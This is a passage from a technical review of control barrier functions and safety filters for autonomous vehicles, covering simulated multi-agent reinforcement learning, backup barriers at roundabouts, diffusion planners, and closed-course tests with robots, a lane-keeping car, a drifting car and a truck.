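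In *Prescribed Performance Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Roundabout Navigation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a simulated car 10 points for reaching its exit and −5 for a crash. At every time step, the car also receives its speed as a fraction of the top speed. A manoeuvre that raises the risk of a crash by one percentage point therefore lowers the expected reward by 0.15 points, not counting the speed rewards lost after a crash. Driving faster by a tenth of the top speed for two time steps adds 0.2 points.

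A larger penalty does not reliably solve the problem. Ahmad and colleagues multiplied the safety penalties of four standard learning methods by 5 and by 10 in a simulated bottleneck. The best method's success rate fell from 75 to 72 and then 66 per cent, and the other methods' rates rose and fell without a clear pattern. Another approach limits the expected total violations over a drive, but this still allows a violation at any given moment. A barrier condition applies at every moment, and a gain in speed cannot make up for breaking it.

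### Where the barrier enters

The simplest way to combine a learned policy with a control barrier function is to filter the policy's actions at run time. The filter works with any policy, but the policy was trained without its corrections. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that a barrier filter can make even a linear system with a stabilising controller circle endlessly or settle at the wrong point. They therefore tune the controller and the filter together.

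Researchers can also run the filter during training. The simulated car then executes the corrected command, and the policy learns what happens when it proposes an unsafe one. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment for robots that play a touchdown game, so that the policies learn tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections.

The reward can also include the barrier condition, as a penalty on commands that violate it. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) train a policy with both this kind of reward and a filter, then remove the filter after training. Their humanoid robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter, but the forward invariance proof no longer applies because nothing checks the network's commands.

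### A barrier inside the policy

HMARL-CBF, by Ahmad and colleagues, keeps the barrier in the policy permanently and splits the driving task into two levels. At the upper level, each car chooses one of five skills: cruise, speed up, slow down, change lanes left or change lanes right. A skill ends when the car completes it, for instance by gaining a set amount of speed, or when it reaches its time limit.

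At the lower level, a second network carries out the skill. It outputs the settings of a quadratic program, including the weights in the objective, the gains and the size of the safety circles, and the program computes the acceleration and steering. The barrier conditions for other vehicles, road edges and tollbooths are hard constraints, while the target speed and heading are soft constraints. The training algorithm can calculate how a small change in each setting would change the program's solution, so it can improve the settings with the same methods used for an ordinary policy.

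Ahmad and colleagues tested the method in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with 15 to 40 learning cars per scene. A car succeeds if it reaches its destination without crashing or leaving the road. The last three columns of the table show the effect of changing the method or the road.

| Scene | Best method without barriers | HMARL-CBF | Skills chosen at random | Road-edge conditions left out half the time | Lanes 3.25 m wide instead of 3.5 m |
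|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 48% | 99% | 94% | 91% | 99% |
| Intersection | 73% | 97% | 86% | 80% | 90% |
| Roundabout | 85% | 99% | 68% | 60% | 98% |
| Bottleneck | 75% | 99% | 65% | 55% | 97% |
| Tollgate | 11% | 99% | 91% | 92% | 99% |

Success was close to 100 per cent from the beginning of training, because the barrier conditions restrict even an untrained policy. The upper level matters almost as much as the road-edge conditions. Cars with all their barrier conditions but randomly chosen skills failed about a third of the time in the roundabout and the bottleneck. Skills learned at the intersection reached 96 per cent success in merging and in the roundabout when combined with a newly trained upper level.

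When the researchers replaced the barrier program with an ordinary feedback controller, success fell to 14 per cent at the intersection and to zero in the other scenes. This drop probably overstates the value of the barriers, because the weakened versions may have been badly tuned. A policy without the two levels also scored zero in every scene, although similar standard methods reached up to 85 per cent in the main comparison.

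### Why a method with a proof still fails

The theorem behind HMARL-CBF states that the cars are safe if every barrier condition holds at the start and the program satisfies all of them from then on. It does not show that the program always has a solution when acceleration and steering are limited. It also applies equally to all settings of the program, although these made a large difference in the simulations. With settings fixed at the ends of their permitted ranges, success fell to 52 per cent in merging and to zero in the other four scenes.

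The simulator also violates the starting condition. It inserts a new car as soon as another leaves, and a crashed car stays on the road as an obstacle for two seconds. A crash effectively stops the vehicle ahead instantly, so the braking that the condition requires of the car behind can suddenly exceed what its brakes can deliver. MetaDrive moves the cars with a physics engine, while the barrier conditions use the kinematic bicycle model. The printed conditions also contain errors, such as a missing acceleration term in the rule for other cars.

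Ahmad and colleagues attribute the drop in success rate at the intersection with narrow lanes to cars that got stuck while changing lanes and ran out of time, or that hit the road edge. Only hitting the road edge is a safety failure, and so contradicts the theorem. The study does not count the two kinds of failure separately, so a success rate of 97 per cent could mean a collision rate anywhere from 0 to 3 per cent.

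The roundabout study by Li and colleagues also shows that a filter guarantees little on its own. Their policy chooses a speed and a curvature, a predictive controller turns these into acceleration and steering, and a barrier filter with an ellipse around each car checks the result. If the filter changes the command substantially, the next training update pulls the policy towards the corrected motion. The complete system succeeded in 96 per cent of drives, compared with 67.5 per cent for a policy that controls the car directly. A version with the same filter but a simpler predictive controller succeeded in only 39 per cent. These rates would fit averages over 80 drives.

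The weakness probably lies in the filter's condition, which requires h at the next time step to be at least a fixed fraction of its present value. In the paper's model, the car's next position depends on its present speed, and a braking command changes only the speed, so the filter as printed can steer but not brake.

### Rewards based on the barrier condition

In *Beyond Safety Filtering*, published in May 2026, Xu and Alrifaee use the barrier only to train the driving policy. At every training step, they check whether the commands that two cars have just chosen satisfy the barrier condition. If they do, the reward does not change. Otherwise, the cars receive a penalty proportional to the violation, up to a maximum of 1. The same method applies to the road edges.

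They compared this reward with two common ones in a simulated intersection, using small-scale cars with a 16 cm wheelbase and a top speed of 1 m/s. One common reward penalises short distances, and the other penalises a short time to collision, assuming both cars keep their velocity. All the policies drove without a filter for 60 seconds. The score was the number of cars that reached their exits minus the number of collisions, with a deduction for jerky driving.

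| Reward | Average score over all settings tried | Best score | Correction a filter would have made to the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier condition | 7.2 | 8.5 | 1.3% |
| Time to collision | −2.3 | 7.7 | 1.9% |
| Distance | −2.8 | 4.5 | 10.0% |

The averages depend on which settings the researchers chose to try, 9 for the barrier reward and 20 or more for each of the others. The best scores are a fairer comparison, and on those the barrier reward has a modest lead over the time-to-collision reward. The barrier reward is easier to use because it has one parameter to tune instead of two and performed well across the whole range tested.

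The study does not report collisions separately, so it does not show whether the policies stayed safe without a filter. A score of 8.5 could come from nine exits without a crash or from twelve exits and three crashes. A later study by the same group, *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026), did count collisions. It trained policies for full-size simulated cars on two real road layouts and let them drive without a filter. On the map used for training, cars trained with a barrier reward of the same type collided 0.71 times per kilometre, against 0.86 with the time-to-collision reward. On a map they had not seen, the barrier reward led to more collisions than the time-to-collision reward, 1.61 per kilometre against 1.27.

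The cause is that the condition covers only the next step. Suppose a car drives at 50 km/h towards a stopped vehicle, and the condition lets the distance shrink by at most 20 per cent in each 0.1-second step, as in this reward. The car covers 1.4 m per step, so the condition first requires braking when less than 7 m remain. With a braking limit of 6 m/s², the car needs 16 m to stop. The policy therefore receives no penalty until the car is too close for any command to prevent the crash.

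### The Backup-Horizon barrier

In the same November 2026 paper, Xu and colleagues replace the one-step condition with a barrier that looks ahead until every vehicle has stopped. It is a backup barrier, and the backup manoeuvre is full braking while steering along the planned route. At every update, the filter predicts how each car would move if all of them did this. The barrier value B for two cars is the smallest gap between their rectangles along the prediction, minus a clearance of 10 cm. For a road edge, it is the smallest gap between the rectangle and the edge's polyline, minus 2 cm. The filter then requires

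B(next step) ≥ (1 − λ) B(this step)

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, has the role of the gain. As with other backup barriers, the backup command always satisfies the condition. The car in the example stops within 2.4 seconds, and the filter predicts 26 steps.

The condition compares predicted values and uses no derivatives, so the filter can use the exact distance between two rectangles instead of a smooth neural network approximation.

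The condition for a pair of cars depends on both cars' commands, but each car chooses only its own. To solve this, Xu and colleagues have each car send its state and route in one radio message per step. Both cars then compute the same two predictions and, from them, how much the predicted gap may shrink. They divide this allowance, and each measures how much it uses along the same fixed line, the direction of the shortest predicted gap.

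For example, suppose one car follows 10 m behind another, the predictions come within 3 m of each other, and λ is 0.5. Then B is 2.9 m, and the gap may shrink by 1.45 m. The formula gives the larger share, here 76 per cent, to the car approaching the other, so the rear car may use up 1.10 m and the front car 0.35 m. Both shares are measured along the same line, so the gap cannot shrink by more than 1.45 m if each car stays within its share.

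The exact condition is not linear in the controls, so the filter first solves a quadratic program with a linear approximation. It then checks the result against the exact condition, repairs it up to three times if it fails, and applies the backup if no candidate passes. Because the guarantee depends on the exact check, errors in the approximation can make the car brake unnecessarily but cannot make it unsafe within the model.

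### Comparison with other filters

Xu and colleagues tested the filters on ten policies whose training they had stopped early, so that the policies drove fast and collided often. Sixteen cars drove on a roundabout and twelve at an intersection, both modelled on real roads in Aachen, Germany. They tested each filter in 60 one-minute runs. A run loses the guarantee if, at any step, the predicted braking manoeuvre would no longer keep all the required clearances. In a fallback, a car drops the corrected command and carries out the backup, full braking.

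| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Fallbacks per 1,000 car-steps | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – | – |
| One-step condition, discs for car pairs | 0.47 | 60 of 60 | – | 7.1 ms |
| One-step condition, exact shapes | 0.61 | 60 of 60 | – | 8.0 ms |
| Best one-step filter | 0.25 | 60 of 60 | – | 15.8 ms |
| Backup barrier with a fixed horizon | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 | 15.5 ms |
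| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 | 12.3 ms |
| Backup-Horizon, one computer for all cars | 0 | 0 of 60 | 7.4 | 80.6 ms |
| Backup-Horizon, each car for itself | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 | 12.6 ms |

The one-step filters had no exact solution in 18 to 59 per cent of the steps, and all their collisions followed such a step. Using exact shapes did not help them. The Backup-Horizon filter avoided every collision with both exact rectangles and rounded capsules, but it fell back about twice as often with capsules. In these tests, looking far enough ahead prevented the collisions, and exact geometry reduced interventions.

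The methods that look ahead differ less from one another. The ordinary backup barrier lost its guarantee in 14 runs, but no collision followed. Shielding was as safe as the new filter but applied full braking 20 times as often, because it cannot make small corrections to a command.

Computing time hardly limits the decentralised version. With 50 cars on the roundabout, it needed 8 ms per step on average, because cars move slowly in dense traffic and can reach few others before they stop. With 20 or more cars, the centralised version took longer than the 100 ms between updates.

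### Learning with the filter

The longer horizon also improves the reward. On familiar roads, policies trained with a penalty for breaking the Backup-Horizon condition collided 0.05 times per kilometre without a filter, against 0.71 for the one-step reward. The penalised policies' rate rose to 0.59 on the unseen map, so the safety gain did not carry over to new roads.

Xu and colleagues then retrained the ten unsafe policies with the filter switched on and a penalty for every correction. No car collided during this training. Without the filter, the retrained policies collided 0.04 times per kilometre, compared with 0.89 before retraining. Retraining without a filter, on the Backup-Horizon reward, led to a similar result but caused 0.96 collisions per kilometre during training. Such collisions would matter much more on a road than in a simulator. With the filter on, it changed 6 per cent of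 the retrained policies' commands, down from 14 per cent before retraining.

### Against recorded human drivers

The last test used drone recordings of 1,264 cars and vans that drove a total of 115 km through the same roundabout. Xu and colleagues replaced each one with a simulated vehicle that entered at the recorded time and speed and followed the same route. A retrained policy with the filter controlled every simulated vehicle, and none collided or touched a road edge.

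| | Human drivers | Filtered policies |
|---|---|---|
| Median travel time | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Vehicles that stopped before entering | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Arrival time of the next circulating car at which half enter ahead of it | 3.89 s | 1.39 s |
| Median jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) | 0.94 m/s³ | 3.66 m/s³ |

About 90 per cent of the time saved came from the approach to the ring. The policies enter gaps that human drivers pass up, partly because every car has access to the others' routes, and partly because the filter does not account for right of way. In one case where the human driver had waited 5.4 seconds, the car entered just ahead of a circulating one, which had to brake from 8.8 m/s to about 3 m/s. The 14 per cent reduction in travel time is thus relative to drivers who follow a priority rule that the simulated cars do not have to follow. The ride was also much rougher,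 since neither the reward nor the filter discourages jerk.

The absence of collisions over 115 km adds little to the proof, since ordinary drivers routinely cover that distance without a crash. It shows that the method can handle the positions, speeds and vehicle sizes of real traffic. The simulation does not test how the cars interact with people, because it has no human drivers and the researchers excluded periods with pedestrians or cyclists.

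The proof assumes that all vehicles cooperate, that their messages arrive reliably and without delay, and that the cars move exactly as the model predicts. The simulation meets all three assumptions because it uses the same equations and time step as the filter. On a real road, small deviations would exceed the 10 cm clearance between cars. A car that can brake at only 5 m/s² instead of the assumed 6 m/s² needs 19.3 m to stop from 50 km/h, not 16.1 m. If a message arrives one step late, the position it gives can be off by up to 1.4 m. The proof also covers only the moments when the filter updates, so the corners of crossing cars could touch between updates.

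A solvable optimization program does not guarantee safety if the vehicle model is inaccurate. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) describes a filter that limits the vehicle's commands to what its tyres can deliver. Without this limit, the program remained solvable at every step, but the smallest barrier value in the simulations fell from +0.29 to −0.05, meaning the vehicle left the safe set.

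### Filters inside diffusion planners

Some learned planners imitate human driving instead of maximising a reward. A diffusion planner, for example, produces a whole trajectory at once. It starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by a network that has learned from recorded drives what real trajectories look like. The result usually resembles good driving, but nothing in the network rules out a collision in an unfamiliar situation.

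*PC-Diffuser* (Ku and Lyu, 2026) places a barrier filter inside this process. At each step, a simulated bicycle model follows the network's current estimate of the finished trajectory. The filter keeps the steering and lowers the speed where the barrier condition requires it. The method then adds the appropriate noise to the corrected trajectory and returns it to the planner, so the remaining steps can adapt the plan to the correction. The barrier represents each car as a capsule and uses the shortest distance between the long axes of two cars.

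They tested the method on nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded city traffic in which the simulated vehicles nearby adjust their speed to the car ahead. They selected 68 scenarios from one of nuPlan's standard sets, all those in which the unmodified planner crashed.

| Method | Collision rate in these scenarios | nuPlan score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified planner | 100% | 0.00 |
| Other safety methods (five variants) | 74–89% | 0.07–0.15 |
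| PC-Diffuser, filter applied only at the end | 17% | 0.47 |
| PC-Diffuser, filter applied at every step | 10% | 0.59 |

One of the weaker methods applies barrier conditions to the sequence of noise-removal steps. This constrains how the plan changes from one noise-removal step to the next, but safety depends on how the car moves over time, and the resulting trajectories could be physically impossible. Another method, which combined a barrier with predictive control, swerved into the oncoming lane in one example to avoid a crash. Ku and Lyu's filter changes only the speed, so it cannot do that or steer around an obstacle.

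The drop from 100 to 10 per cent exaggerates the benefit, because the researchers chose scenarios in which the unmodified planner failed. The percentages for the other methods also fit a set of 70 scenarios better than one of 68, although two extra scenarios could not explain so large a drop. On the full set, the score rose from 0.83 to 0.88. The selected scenarios make up about 7 per cent of that set, so their increase from 0 to 0.59 accounts for about 0.04 of the 0.05 gain. The filter therefore had little effect on the score in the remaining scenarios. On a separate set of hard scenarios, the score rose from 0.69 to 0.78.

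The paper proves that a permitted speed always exists, since the car can choose to stand still. This assumes the car can change speed at will, but stopping from 15 m/s within a tenth of a second would take 150 m/s², far more than a car's brakes can deliver. The derivative in the proof contains only the car's own speed, so the argument holds only for stationary neighbours. When another car approaches, the distance shrinks even if the filtered car has stopped.

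Ku and Lyu attribute the remaining collisions to simulated neighbours that close in on the car from all sides, and name a more realistic simulator as future work. Computing time is also an obstacle. Planning takes five times as long with the filter at every step as without it. The planner then produces two plans a second, so a car at 15 m/s travels 7.5 m between plans. Filtering only the final trajectory makes planning take 1.5 times as long.

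## Closed-course experiments with robots, cars and trucks

The simulated cars moved exactly as equations or a physics engine determined, whereas real vehicles have delayed steering and brakes, tyres that slip and sensors that make errors. On a laboratory floor or a closed test track, a filter can fail without endangering other road users. Researchers usually keep part of the scene artificial, such as a lane defined only in software or a recording in place of the vehicle ahead.

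### Small robots

Ames and colleagues' 2019 survey describes an experiment in which a Khepera, a small wheeled laboratory robot, stayed in a lane while following another robot. One program enforced both a barrier on the time gap to the robot ahead and the lane barrier that subtracts the lateral stopping distance. The robot's controls are a driving force and a turning torque, and the torque affects the heading one derivative later than a car's steering angle does. The model therefore tracks a point ahead of the wheels, which brings the torque into the first derivative of the lane barrier. Both barriers stayed non-negative in the experiment, as they had in simulation.

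In *Provably-Safe Autonomous Navigation of Traffic Circles*, Konda, Squires and colleagues built barriers from two evasive manoeuvres, turning as tightly as possible at constant speed and braking to a stop. They cover the road with overlapping discs and require that the robot can complete one of the manoeuvres inside a single disc. At speed v, the tightest turn is a circle of radius v/ω, where ω is the highest turning rate. This circle fits inside a disc of radius r_c if their centres are at most r_c − v/ω apart. The printed barrier compares the squares of the distance between the centres and r_c − v/ω, so it can also be positive when the turning circle is larger than the disc. A designer who uses this barrier must therefore keep the speed below r_c ω.

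One test of the method used three real robots on the Robotarium, an arena that researchers can use remotely. The robot with the filter waited for another to pass, merged into the circle and followed a slower robot at a safe distance. The filter's barrier for other vehicles assumes that they carry out the same evasive manoeuvre, but the two other robots represented human drivers and had no filter. The desired speed was 0.1 m/s on a circle of 0.7 m radius, where a lap takes 44 seconds, so the robots had far more time to react than cars do.

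Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2026) combine real and simulated traffic in *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles*. Small robots with car-like steering drive on a laboratory floor while cameras track their positions. The Carla simulator shows each robot as a car among virtual cars and generates the camera and laser images that the robot uses. The motion, onboard computing and radio messages are real, while the scenery and much of the traffic are simulated.

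Each vehicle solves a quadratic program with barriers for the road edges, the vehicle ahead and merging traffic. A neural network sets the gains and the target command. In tests with 5, 10 and 12 vehicles, more than half of them physical robots, every vehicle with the learned settings reached its destination without a collision. With hand-tuned settings for the same barriers, only 50 to 77 per cent did, about the same share as with a standard car-following formula. The reported results don't separate collisions from failures to arrive, but the training objective penalises negative barrier values, which can occur only if the constraints fail.

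### Fitting the whole car into the barrier

The lane barriers described so far limit the lateral offset and account for the car's heading separately, if at all. *Lane-Keeping Guardian with Safety Filter*, a 2025 study by Vörös, Li and colleagues from the University of Michigan and the Toyota Research Institute, combines offset and heading in one barrier. The test car has the same 2.8 m wheelbase and 1.8 m width as the example car but is shorter, at 4 m.

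Let p be the distance from the rear axle to the front bumper (3.4 m), q the distance from the rear axle to the rear bumper (0.6 m), W the width and Y half the width of the lane (1.75 m). The car is inside a straight lane if all four corners are:

d + p sin ψ + (W/2) cos ψ < Y (front left)

d + p sin ψ − (W/2) cos ψ > −Y (front right)

d − q sin ψ + (W/2) cos ψ < Y (rear left)

d − q sin ψ − (W/2) cos ψ > −Y (rear right)

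For small angles, sin ψ is close to ψ and cos ψ is close to 1. With c = Y − W/2 = 0.85 m for the room on each side, the four conditions become

−c ≤ d + pψ ≤ c

−c ≤ d − qψ ≤ c

The two expressions in the middle are the approximate offsets of the centres of the front and rear bumpers. Plotted by heading and offset, the permitted states form a parallelogram. Two corners are at zero heading and an offset of 0.85 m to either side. The other two are at headings of 24 degrees, with the rear axle 0.60 m off centre on the side the car is pointing away from.

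The approximation is conservative. When the car points left, for example, its front left and rear right corners are critical. Because sin ψ is smaller than ψ and cos ψ is smaller than 1, neither corner is further out than the linear formula gives.

A barrier needs a smooth boundary, and a parallelogram has corners. Vörös and colleagues therefore use the largest ellipse that fits inside it. To find this ellipse, take the two bumper offsets as coordinates. The parallelogram then becomes a square with sides of 2c, and the largest ellipse inside a square is a circle. The change of coordinates scales all areas by the same factor, so the circle corresponds to the largest ellipse in the original diagram:

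h = c² − (d + pψ)² − (d − qψ)²

The paper divides this by p² + q², which changes neither the safe set nor the steering law.

Since h contains the heading, the steering angle appears in its first derivative, and one gain is enough. At constant speed, inserting ḋ = v sin ψ and ψ̇ = (v/L) tan δ gives

ḣ = −2v sin ψ [2d + (p − q)ψ] − (2v/L) G tan δ

G = (p − q) d + (p² + q²) ψ

The condition ḣ ≥ −k h holds with equality at the steering angle δ_s, where

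tan δ_s = L (k h − 2v sin ψ [2d + (p − q)ψ]) / (2v G)

The filter uses the smaller of the driver's tan δ and tan δ_s if G is positive, and the larger if G is negative. If G is zero, steering has no effect on ḣ, and the filter leaves the driver's command unchanged. This is harmless because the car is then either in the middle of the lane and parallel to it, where h is at its maximum, or already heading back towards the middle, so that h is rising.

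Suppose the test car travels at 8 m/s, 0.2 m left of the centre and pointing 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) to the left. The front bumper is 0.54 m off centre and the rear bumper 0.14 m, so h = 0.41 m². With k = 1 per second, the formula gives tan δ_s = −0.067. The filter therefore requires the driver to steer at least 3.9 degrees to the right, which produces a sideways acceleration of 1.5 m/s².

On the edge of the ellipse, h is zero and the speed cancels out of the formula for δ_s, so the steering angle that keeps the car inside depends only on its offset and heading. In the worst case this angle is about 10 degrees, which makes the car turn on a circle of 16 m radius. The sideways acceleration needed increases with the square of the speed, from 4 m/s² at 8 m/s to 6 m/s² at 10 m/s and 39 m/s² at 25 m/s. With 8 m/s² of grip, the car can follow the circle only at speeds up to about 11 m/s. Above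 that, the ellipse includes states in which the tyres can't keep the car inside it.

A simulation in the paper matches this calculation. The car starts at 8 m/s in the middle of the lane, pointing 14.3 degrees to the right, a state almost exactly on the edge of the ellipse. The filter's initial correction reaches about 4 m/s².

### A driver who tries to leave the lane

Vörös and colleagues then tested the filter on a real car with a human driver. The custom-built car has a motor in each wheel and electronic steering, so a computer can change the driver's command before it reaches the wheels. Satellite positioning and motion sensors measured the car's state 200 times a second, and the filter ran at the same rate, so at 10 m/s the car moves 5 cm between updates.

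The tests took place on a skidpad, a large paved area without traffic. A controller brought the car to 6, 8 or 10 m/s and held that speed. The computer then drew a straight virtual lane 3.5 m wide around the car, with the car parallel to it and 0.1 m from its centre. The driver tried to steer out of the lane. He couldn't see it and knew only that the car had started near the middle, but he could sense the edges from the way the filter responded.

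The car stayed in the lane at all three speeds. The filter left the driver's steering unchanged near the middle of the lane, steered back when the car approached an edge, and returned control once the car was roughly parallel to the lane. The steering angle changed abruptly when the filter intervened, but the sideways acceleration stayed below 2 m/s². The worst point on the edge of the ellipse would require 6 m/s² at 10 m/s, so the tests did not reach the hardest states in the safe set.

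The car left the ellipse slightly in places, although the proof rules this out for the kinematic bicycle model. In the measurements, the car's rotation lagged behind the steering angle, a delay that Vörös and colleagues attribute to tyre behaviour and flexibility in the steering system. The car keeps drifting during the delay, by about 10 cm in 0.3 seconds at 10 m/s and a heading of 2 degrees.

The lane still contained the car because the ellipse is smaller than the set of states in which all four corners are inside. When the car is parallel to the lane, the ellipse ends at an offset of 0.60 m and the body reaches the line at 0.85 m, which leaves a margin of 25 cm for model errors. The margin shrinks to less than 3 cm at the front corner where the ellipse touches the parallelogram, at a heading of 12 degrees. It results from fitting an ellipse into a parallelogram and was not chosen to match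 the model errors. A longer delay or a higher speed could use it up.

These tests used real tyres and steering and a human driver who kept working against the filter. But the lane was straight and virtual, the speed was constant, and the position measurements were far better than a camera could get from worn lane markings. Vörös and colleagues leave it to another part of the system to decide whether the driver means to change lanes. They also say that higher speeds need a model that includes tyre forces and steering flexibility. *Safe Lane-Keeping With Control Barrier Functions* (Vörös, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a later journal article, adds an analysis of passenger comfort and reports further tests in which the filter kept a car in its lane.

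### Compensating for slow steering

Chen, Vörös and colleagues (2026) simulate the steering delay explicitly in *Safe Lane-Keeping with Lag-compensating Control Barrier Functions*. The wheels follow the command according to η̇ = (u − η)/ξ, where η is the tangent of the actual wheel angle, u is the commanded value, and the lag ξ is 0.3 seconds. With the original filter, the simulated car leaves the ellipse at 10 m/s.

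Their remedy applies the same filter to a predicted state:

d̂ = d + ξ v ψ

ψ̂ = ψ + ξ (v/L) η

If we differentiate ψ̂ and substitute the equation for η̇, the actual wheel angle cancels and leaves (v/L) u. For small headings, the predicted state therefore moves exactly like a car without lag, and the filter can keep h(d̂, ψ̂) non-negative.

The real state then stays in the ellipse too. Because h is concave, it never rises above its tangent, so the predicted value of h is at most h + ξḣ. The filter keeps the predicted value non-negative, so ḣ ≥ −h/ξ, which is the ordinary first-order condition with a gain of 1/ξ, or 3.3 per second. The proof requires both the real and the predicted state to start in the ellipse, so a longer lag leaves fewer permitted starting states.

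The higher-order condition fails in this comparison because steering has no effect on the ellipse's barrier when the car is in the middle of the lane and parallel to it. Near this state, the filter's steering command grew without limit. A backstepping barrier kept the car safe but required harder steering and allowed fewer starting states. One coefficient in the formulas has a sign error. It contains p + q, where the 2025 paper correctly has p − q.

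### Close to the limit of grip

A safety filter has much less grip available during racing and drifting. *Control Barrier Functions for Shared Control and Vehicle Safety* (2025) describes tests in which a real car drifted through a figure of eight while a person and a barrier filter shared control. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues point out in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) that earlier work on drifting used a safe set built for one fixed friction coefficient, so the set is too large on a more slippery road.

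They replace the barrier formula with a neural network. For each state, the network estimates how close the car would come to the edge of the road over the next 12 seconds if it steered and braked as well as possible while disturbances worked against it. This resembles a backup barrier, but the calculation searches for the best manoeuvre instead of fixing one in advance. The network also receives the friction coefficient and the shape of the road edges up to 254 m ahead, so the same network works on different roads and surfaces. The vehicle model has eight states and includes tyre slip and limits on steering speed.

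This filter never differentiates the network, so it can't set up a quadratic program. Instead, at each update it predicts the next state for each of 129 commands and keeps the commands for which the barrier's value doesn't fall too fast. It then chooses the one closest to the driver's command. If no command passes, a learned recovery policy takes over.

A professional driver, told to approach the boundary, and an automatic racing controller each drove a full-size car with this filter on a skidpad. The car stayed within the corridor in every session. One per cent of the measured accelerations exceeded 0.99 g (9.7 m/s²), about five times the highest sideways acceleration in the tests of the elliptical barrier. With the racing controller, lap times differed by only 3.1 per cent between three versions of the network.

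The barrier measures the distance to the edge from the car's centre of gravity and doesn't allow for the car's width, so a car 1.8 m wide could have almost half its body over the line and still count as inside. The network is also an approximation, and Sahin and colleagues state that they have no proof for it. Their evidence for safety is that the car stayed within the corridor in the tests.

### A neural driving network with a barrier layer

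In *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2022) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested a neural network that drove a real car from camera images and had a quadratic program as its last layer. The earlier layers estimate the car's offset, heading and speed and the position of an obstacle, propose a command, and choose the gains. The last layer enforces second-order barrier conditions for the two lane edges and for a disc around the obstacle, and outputs acceleration and steering rate. As in the later HMARL-CBF, training differentiates through the program, so the network learns how conservative the gains should be in each scene.

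The researchers collected about two hours of real driving and expanded it to about 400,000 images with VISTA, a simulator that generates new camera views from recorded ones. They trained the network to imitate a predictive controller that was given the exact positions of everything in the scene. During training, they could drop the limits on the controls so that the program always had a solution, and restore them when the network drove. They acknowledge that the program may still have no solution for inputs the network has never seen.

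The crash rates in the paper come from VISTA, where the network had to avoid a car on the road:

| Version of the network | Crash rate | Average smallest distance to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Without barrier layer | 53% | 0.43 m |
| With barrier layer, positions estimated from camera images | 28% | 0.55 m |
| With barrier layer, exact positions | 3% | 0.61 m |

The barrier layer roughly halved the crash rate, and using exact positions removed most of the remaining crashes. In most of its failures, therefore, the layer was enforcing the condition for an obstacle in the wrong place. Errors in the obstacle's sideways position did the most harm. The method covers each obstacle with a large disc centred to one side, which leaves the car a clear way past. If the network puts the obstacle on the wrong side of the lane, the disc pushes the car towards it. Xiao and colleagues attribute the last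 3 per cent to differences between the model and the simulated car and to the time between updates.

The real-car tests used a 2019 Lexus RX 450h on a rural site covered in snow and ice. For safety, most obstacles were virtual cars inserted into the camera images, and only a few runs used a real parked car. The network steered using only the camera images, and precise satellite positioning recorded the car's path for later evaluation.

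For the real car, the paper shows individual paths but gives no crash or intervention counts. In two sharp bends, the network without lane barriers tended to leave the road, and the one with them stayed closer to it. In one run around an obstacle, the barrier layer increased a distance that was already sufficient. In another, it corrected a command that would have failed to avoid the car ahead. In one of these runs, the car got into the deep snow beside the road and came back only slowly, even with the steering at its limit. The barrier's kinematic model ignores tyre slip, so it would have predicted a quick return. The paper's claim that the layer reduced crashes and interventions therefore rests on simulated crash rates and a few paths on the test site.

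### A truck whose brakes respond late

The main difficulty with trucks is that the braking they deliver differs from the braking the computer requests. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022) used a full-size International ProStar+ truck without a trailer in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*. They describe this as the first experiment with control barrier functions on a road vehicle, although *Safeguard Protected Preview Lane Keeping Control for Automated Vehicles* reports an earlier test of a lane-keeping safeguard.

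Their barrier is the distance to the vehicle ahead minus a safe distance that depends on both speeds:

h = D − (2 + 1.1v + 0.6v_L + 0.03v² − 0.03 v v_L − 0.03v_L²)

The safe distance is 21.5 m when both vehicles travel at 16 m/s and 2 m when they are at a standstill. The gain is 0.1 per second. The vehicle ahead sends its position, speed and acceleration by radio. When the vehicle ahead braked hard in simulation, the nominal cruise controller came too close, while the filtered controller kept h positive.

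On the test track, a human steered the truck while the computer controlled its speed. To make the runs comparable, Alan and colleagues recorded a human driver braking hard once and sent the recording to the truck as if it came from the vehicle ahead. A real vehicle also imitated the recorded motion, but only to make the scene visible. They judged safety by calculating h from the recording, so a run could fail without a crash.

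Both the filtered and the nominal controllers failed consistently on the real truck. The truck's acceleration lagged behind the command and differed from it by up to about 4 m/s². When the researchers fed this difference into the simulation, the simulated filter failed too.

### Input-to-state safety

Alan and colleagues treat the difference as a disturbance w, so that v̇ = a + w, and assume that it never exceeds a bound δ_w. Let g be the coefficient of the acceleration a in ḣ. The disturbance can then lower ḣ by at most |g| δ_w. The robust filter adds a margin to the barrier condition:

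ḣ ≥ −k h + g²/ε

Here ḣ is the rate that the model predicts without the disturbance, and ε is a positive constant that the designer chooses. In the worst case, the true rate of change is at least −k h + g²/ε − |g| δ_w. The last two terms together are never less than −ε δ_w²/4, because adding ε δ_w²/4 to them gives a perfect square. The true barrier value therefore satisfies

ḣ ≥ −k h − ε δ_w²/4

so h can't fall below −ε δ_w²/(4k) if it starts above that value. This property is called input-to-state safety. The system may leave the original safe set, but only by an amount that depends on the size of the disturbance, and the designer can reduce this amount by choosing a smaller ε.

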